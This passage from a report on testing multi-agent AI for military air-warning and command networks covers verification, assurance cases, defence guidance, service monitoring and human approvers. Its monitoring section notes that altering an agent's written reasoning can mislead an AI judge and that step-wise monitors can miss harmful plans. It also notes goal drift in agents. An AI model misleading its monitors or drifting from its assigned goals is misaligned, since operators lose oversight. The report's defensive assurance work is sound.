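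Proofs like these would be valuable for the message-handling software in a command network, where an enemy could exploit a memory error. They would not detect the stale summary, because there every program exits normally and the false track still returns. But now that proofs take less work to write, it is more practical to verify the version-number rule in the screens' actual code, and to repeat the proof whenever someone changes that code.

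### The property and the model

A proof is useful only if it establishes the right property, and a small mistake in a property can change its meaning completely. In one *AgentVerify* template, if a critical action occurs, a human confirms it within a set number of steps. Read literally, this would allow the response planner to launch fighters before the approver confirms the launch. The rule for the air-warning network must require approval before the launch.

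A property can also hold trivially. For example, the withdrawal property holds in a model where fusion never withdraws anything. The analyst should therefore confirm that the model can reach a withdrawal, then remove the version check and check that the proof fails. Moon and Varshney's software automatically rejects properties that hold trivially or that don't distinguish correct behaviour from faulty behaviour.

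Language models can help write properties and models, but a valid formula may still have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language, and 96.1% of the translations were valid but only 24.8% were correct. Newer models are probably better. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate plans for a model checker, which then judged whether each plan was valid. The combined accuracy score was 96.3%, leaving out the 7% of cases where the translation was unusable. GPT-5 scored 99.65% when it judged the plans directly. The checker was reliable, but it checked only the translations, and some of these passed without fully capturing the original plan's meaning.

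A mathematically correct proof can still give a wrong prediction if its model of the agents is wrong. Albayaydh and Zhao ran auctions in which, according to a well-known theorem, a bidder can do no better than bid exactly what the item is worth to it. One language model did so in all 30 trials and another in only one. The theorem shows what the best bid is, but a prediction based on it also assumes that the agents will find that bid. Similarly, a proof that assumes the approver reads every option may not hold for a tired officer who skims them.

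The analyst can find some of these errors by checking that the model allows every step in logs of the real network. If a log shows the planner resending an old option and the model doesn't allow this, the model is wrong and the analyst must repeat the proof. Even if the model allows every logged step, it may still lack an event that hasn't happened yet.

The proof for the version numbers, for example, treats track 12 as one object with one number. If the neighbouring sector sends the false track back as track 40, the screen correctly accepts it as new. The approver then sees the same false aircraft again, even though the proof is still valid.

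## Deciding to field the network and checking it in service

Proofs, simulations and trials each leave gaps, so an official deciding whether to field the air-warning network needs to know what conclusions they support together.

### From results to an assurance case

An assurance case consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and the argument that links the two. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes it as a logical structure for organising evidence about a product and its development. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak part for networks of agents. Testers may have clear claims and plenty of results, but no good reason to think the fielded network will behave as the tested one did.

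Suppose the contractor for the air-warning network claims that the network will not show the approver false aircraft. As evidence, it reports that all five components passed their tests and that 30,000 simulated watches produced no violation of the withdrawal property.

The claim fails even if the evidence is sound. The withdrawal property covers only tracks that fusion has withdrawn, so a false track that fusion never identifies as false could stay on the screen all night without violating it. The component tests used inputs that testers chose, not the ones other components would send. The simulated watches contained at most 60 tracks. Headquarters may also install a new language model next month.

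A narrower claim survives: *with the tested language model, at most 60 tracks, jamming bursts no longer than those in the test data and no enemy tampering with messages, a withdrawn track stays on a display for more than 60 seconds in fewer than one in 10,000 watches that include a withdrawal. This claim expires on 31 March.*

Even this claim needs more than 30,000 clean runs. Suppose the simulation could understate the violation rate by a factor of two, and the log checker misses one violation in five. A real rate of one in 10,000 could then appear as one in 20,000 in the simulation, and the checker would detect only one in 25,000. Ruling out a real rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 75,000 clean runs. The table shows the rest of the case.

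| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Violations are rare in the simulation | 75,000 different watches with no reported violation | The checker may miss some wordings more often than others |
| The simulation understates the rate by no more than a factor of two | Its predicted delays match exercise data that the builder had not seen | Exercises are too short to contain the rare failures |
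| An old summary can't restore a withdrawn track | A proof of the version-number rule in the screens' code | The track may return under a new number |
| The network operates only in the tested conditions | Software measures traffic and jamming, and switches to the old display outside the limits | Officers must be able to use the old display at short notice |

A reviewer should concentrate on the second row. Exercises can confirm ordinary delays, but the factor of two for failures nobody has yet seen is a judgement, and the official should know that. The case also leaves out whether real aircraft disappear and whether the approver rejects bad options, which need their own claims and evidence.

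### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about broad and narrow claims in August 2026, after reviewing how armed forces test AI. They screened 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. The practices covered eight subjects, including robustness, security and human-machine teaming, and three stages: component tests, integration tests and monitoring after deployment. They also interviewed a dozen specialists.

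They then asked what each practice assumes about the system under test, and kept only the assumptions that the description stated or directly implied. The table applies the eight remaining assumptions to the air-warning network.

| What testers assume | How the air-warning network could break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two plans each move a pair of fighters, but one leaves another sector unguarded |
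| They can specify the inputs in advance | Ranking decides where the radar looks, and so what arrives next |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | A neighbouring sector starts to send tracks |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | A small early difference changes every later step of a plan |
| Results stay current until someone declares a change | The running log grows while every version number stays the same |
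| The objective stays fixed | The planner starts to put saving fuel ahead of identifying aircraft |
| Component tests predict behaviour inside the network | The planner receives ranking's free text instead of a tester's |
| A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Options arrive faster than the approver can read them |

The study proposes replacing the first seven assumptions with ten claims that an assurance case might support. Three concern what the system may do: that the agent has a limited role in stated conditions, that evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and that software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect.

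Three more claims concern change. The first is that testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. The second is that they can find its cause and judge whether it was justified. The third is that corrections reach everything that relied on the mistaken information, in time to matter. This third claim is hard to satisfy in the air-warning network, because deleting a false remark from the running log won't remove it from a summary that has already repeated it.

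The remaining four claims concern combinations of agents. They are that testers have measured how the network's behaviour differs from what component tests predicted, can observe the messages between agents, can trace failures to their origin and describe how errors spread, and can detect new capabilities or goals that emerge when the agents are combined.

Richard and colleagues include no claim for the eighth assumption, about human supervision, because evidence for it requires experiments on people and because nobody can judge whether an operator trusts a system the right amount without first measuring how the system behaves.

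The study's main limitation is that the researchers tested no system. They inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and of test methods, many of which predate agents. They acknowledge that classified programmes and informal practice may already fill some of the gaps, and that they chose interviewees through personal relationships. They also acknowledge that many of the proposed methods come from preprints and have not been tried in command and control. The paper doesn't report how many of the 240 practices depend on each assumption, so readers can't tell which failed assumption would undermine the most testing.

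Experiments described earlier support some of the inferences. Runs of the same agents vary a great deal, and teams of agents have behaved less safely than single agents using the same model. The claim that objectives drift has less support in this setting. It is based on benchmarks where agents under pressure gradually departed from their assigned goals, but none of those benchmarks involved a headquarters.

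### What official guidance requires

American guidance offers limited help in showing that combined AI systems won't misbehave. Richard and colleagues report that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, in a 2024 framework on systems integration, acknowledges behaviour that testers can't trace to any one component. Their review found that documented practice still doesn't support broad claims about how a whole system behaves.

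The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that standard experimental designs tend to make machine learning look more predictable than it is, because they assume that a system's behaviour changes smoothly between the tested conditions. Testers should therefore measure average and worst-case performance separately, using adversarial searches for the worst case.

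The guidebook discusses interaction in most detail when it covers *runtime assurance*. Engineers place a simpler, more dependable system beside the AI component, and a decision module switches between them moment by moment. In the air-warning network, the fallback for the planner might be a fixed list of standard responses. Testers must then verify that the module detects when the planner is undependable, that it switches to the fallback and back in time, that the fallback is good enough, and that the parts don't produce harmful emergent behaviour together. If the fallback is a person, testers must also check for problems with attention, fatigue and response time.

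That last group of checks matters because the safeguard adds failure modes. For instance, if the fallback issues two orders and the planner resumes without a record of them, the planner may assign the same fighters again. Under the guidebook, testers must look for such behaviour, but its list of checks doesn't specify how long to look or what rate of it to accept. The emerging problems of testing generative AI are also left to a later edition, so the guidebook doesn't cover two language models that exchange free text.

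The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, while the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. A team whose network sends tasks to drones may need both documents.

Britain's main rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that uses "must" for duties and "should" for good practice. Taking care that AI performs properly alongside other AI is only a "should", but several of the duties are still relevant to interaction. Teams must analyse any differences between the test environment and the operational one, monitor performance and operating conditions in service, and test both old and new behaviour after an update. They must not adopt AI for an application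 if the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk.

The directive leaves quantities to local judgement, requiring monitoring at an "appropriate" rate. Its examples of a substantive change to the system that hosts the AI cover processors and operating systems but not a second AI component. The ministry's cover note calls the directive an "aiming point" because many supporting tools are still in development. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that the monitoring duty has not yet become a concrete requirement in contracts. A supplier might therefore not be obliged to provide the logs needed for monitoring.

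The Military Aviation Authority (2025) accepts that AI in military aircraft may create safety risks that are hard to quantify, and considers it impossible at present to prescribe a solution that does not rely on protection in the surrounding design. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Defence AI Centre's handbook for industry encourages suppliers to document whole systems. The handbook's system cards record risks and operating environment in one place, which would help a reviewer notice that the planner and summary share a language model.

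The published principles that NATO allies adopted in 2021 are more general. They call for testing and assurance within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, and for the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. They don't specify who must test the agents together when each nation in a coalition brings its own.

### Checks after fielding

Limited first use can reveal problems that the simulation left out. For the first month, the air-warning network could run at one site beside the existing system, with officers acting only on the existing one. That would provide about 90 watches. If none contains a violation, the result rules out only a violation rate above about one in 30 watches, so it can't confirm the rate in the assurance case. The trial can still show whether ordinary delays, false tracks and workload match the simulation's predictions.

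Even in full service, evidence accumulates slowly. Thirty sites with three watches a day would take 333 days to complete 30,000 watches, even if every watch included a withdrawal. If headquarters replaces the language model every 30 days, each version completes only 2,700 watches, enough to rule out a rate above about one in 900. Most of the evidence about very rare failures must therefore come from before fielding.

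#### Monitoring the links

Monitors should watch the messages between components as well as each component's output. For the air-warning network, useful measures include how long withdrawals take, how often a component contradicts the one before it, and how often the summary expresses more confidence than the identification did. Dantas and colleagues found runtime monitoring the most mature of the ways to stop unsafe actions by agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65%. But the guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short sequences, so a monitor may approve each step of a plan that is dangerous as a whole.

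A monitor that continually updates its baseline for normal behaviour can also miss slow deterioration. Suppose withdrawals take 30 seconds on average, and the monitor raises an alarm if the average rises by more than three seconds from one month to the next. An increase of two seconds a month would never trigger the alarm, yet after a year withdrawals would take 54 seconds. For this reason, Richard and colleagues recommend pairing such a monitor with a fixed reference.

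Language models can monitor the text, but an agent may mislead them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised an AI judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. A monitor in a command network should therefore give more weight to recorded actions than to the agent's explanations.

AgentGuard, a research framework from 2025, models an agent's normal behaviour while the agent works. It converts the agent's inputs and outputs into events, learns how often one state leads to another, and uses a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance that the agent will reach a bad state.

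Suppose the monitor estimates that the planner keeps 2% of withdrawn tracks in its working notes. At each later update, the planner drops a kept track with probability 0.4, keeps it with probability 0.5 and proposes a response to it with probability 0.1. A kept track therefore leads to a false proposal with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, so the risk per withdrawal is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. If the planner begins to keep 5% of withdrawn tracks, the calculated risk rises to 1%. The monitor can raise an alarm then, possibly before the planner has made a false proposal.

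This calculation assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. If a remark in last week's log makes the planner more likely to propose a response, and the states don't record that remark, the estimate will be wrong. The method also provides no basis for estimating the probability of a step that hasn't been observed.

#### Comparison with a frozen copy

Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the network as officials approved it, including its starting memory, and regularly giving it a sample of live inputs. Suppose a tester runs the frozen planner twice on the same 500 inputs, and the two runs disagree about interception on 12% of them through random variation. The fielded planner and the frozen one disagree on 19%. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so something in the fielded planner's memory has probably changed its behaviour.

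The change may be an improvement, for example if the planner has learned to recognise a regular cargo flight, so an officer has to examine the cases where the frozen copy and the fielded network disagree. The comparison can also miss faults, because the frozen copy receives inputs that the fielded network helped to select. If ranking has stopped pointing the radar north, neither copy will receive data on an aircraft there. If a supplier hosts the language model, the frozen copy can be run only while the supplier keeps the old version available.

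#### Expiry and renewed approval

Evidence should expire on a set date and whenever a specified change occurs. Reid and colleagues, whose list of multi-agent failures appeared earlier, justify renewed approval on the ground that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Testing a newcomer alone is therefore not enough. For the air-warning network, the rules might be:

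| Change | Evidence that still stands | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | Proof of the version-number rule, radar validation | Simulated watches, fault injection, trials with officers |
| New screen of the same type | Almost everything | A check that it runs the verified code and receives every withdrawal |
| Neighbouring sector joins | Tests of single components | Hazard analysis, tests of returning tracks, whole-network simulation |
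| Behaviour departs from the frozen copy | Proofs about unchanged software | Diagnosis, then any test whose result the change could affect |

The last row covers networks that change without an update. Officials can also approve some changes in advance. US regulators do this for medical devices, where a manufacturer may submit a plan for a limited range of modifications. A similar plan for the air-warning network might allow new screens without review but not new links between AI components.

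### The approver as a safeguard

The duty officer's approval protects the network only if the officer notices bad options, has time to reject them and isn't dealing with too many at once.

People often fail at the first of these. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students do a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while those without it noticed 97%. When the aid gave wrong advice, the students using it followed that advice about 65% of the time, although reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants were students and the aid was far simpler than a language model, so the percentages may not apply to duty officers. Related experiments with professional pilots found the same two kinds of error, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

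Response times vary so widely that an average can mislead. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. An aircraft at 480 knots travels about six kilometres in 25 seconds. An approver also has a harder task than a driver, because the evidence for a track may be spread over several screens.

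Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. Performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly at 16. The researchers also proposed a more general warning sign, that performance declines once a person is busy more than 70% of the time. If the air-warning planner sends 30 options an hour and each takes 90 seconds to review carefully, the approver is busy 75% of the time even before a raid begins.

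More automation can make these problems worse. Richard and colleagues summarise research in which greater automation improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation failed. Explanations don't reliably help, and sometimes they increase reliance on a wrong answer by making it sound plausible.

An assurance case should therefore assume that the approving officer catches errors only at a measured rate. If 1% of options are bad and the officer rejects 60% of those, four bad options in every 1,000 still get through. The approval rate is a poor substitute for this measurement, since an officer who accepted everything without reading would be right 99% of the time. Testers can measure the rate by inserting bad options during exercises, at realistic workloads, and recording how many the officer rejects and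 why. If the officer rejects 60 of 100 inserted options, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

The network's design can raise that rate. The screen could show the radar evidence beside the recommendation, so that the approver doesn't have to check the planner's work against a summary written by the same language model. The planner could also send fewer options when the approver falls behind. If it can't, headquarters needs a second approver or a rule that unread options expire without action.

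### The dispute over pace

The US AI Acceleration Strategy, the January 2026 memo that created Agent Network, treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding imperfect AI. Britain has set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to speed adoption at the front line. Others want AI banned from any use connected with nuclear weapons, or proven safe before it is used there.

The case for fielding a network quickly is strongest where the existing system is poor. If today's air-warning system leaves a withdrawn track on screen in one watch in 500, and tests show that the new network does so in fewer than one in 2,000, the network is still well short of the target of one in 10,000. But with 2,700 watches a month across 30 sites, each month of delay would cause about four extra violations. The UK Ministry of Defence directive allows teams to make this kind of argument, that an AI system carries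 no more risk than the technology or people it replaces. Advocates of speed can add that soldiers find problems that no laboratory anticipated.

Opponents can reply that the comparison requires tests that a rushed programme may skip. Old and new systems also fail differently. Officers know the old system's faults, while a new language model could make the same mistake at all 30 sites on the same night, and an enemy who discovers the mistake can choose when to trigger it. CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into service as conditions change or adversaries adapt, so a favourable comparison at launch may not hold later.

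Testing doesn't always cause much delay. At the invented prices used earlier, simulating 75,000 watches would take about five days on 100 machines and cost roughly $49,000, which would fit within the 30 days that US policy allows for deploying a new commercial model. Validation against fresh exercise data and trials with officers would take longer, so a deadline puts those steps at risk. Kapusta and colleagues (2025) propose a claims-based process meant to let the Pentagon field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks, and CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) argues that rigorous methods matter more as AI increases the pace of war. Both positions depend on having test ranges, simulators and staff ready before a new model arrives.

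None of the known false alarms in existing nuclear command systems led to a loss, so a replacement would need extraordinary evidence to show that it was safer. Nobody could field it, wait for a serious failure and then correct it. The presidents of the United States and China affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a limit already has some political support.

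Advocates of AI have two good replies. Better sensor fusion might prevent the next false alarm, so a ban would also carry a risk. And requiring proof that a whole warning network is safe amounts to a permanent ban, because no current method can prove that a language model's account of a situation is true.

These replies count against a general demand for proof, but not against narrower prohibitions. Officials could bar language-model text from nuclear warning displays, or require every alert to carry its original sensor data. Engineers can verify such rules in ordinary software, and the rules would still let AI search recorded data for missed detections, a task that leaves a person days to check the result. For a conventional network such as the air-warning example, officials could reasonably accept weaker evidence at first if the old display stays available and the approver can still call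 the fighters back. They would need stronger evidence before connecting the same network to a missile battery, since a missile may reach its target before any correction arrives.
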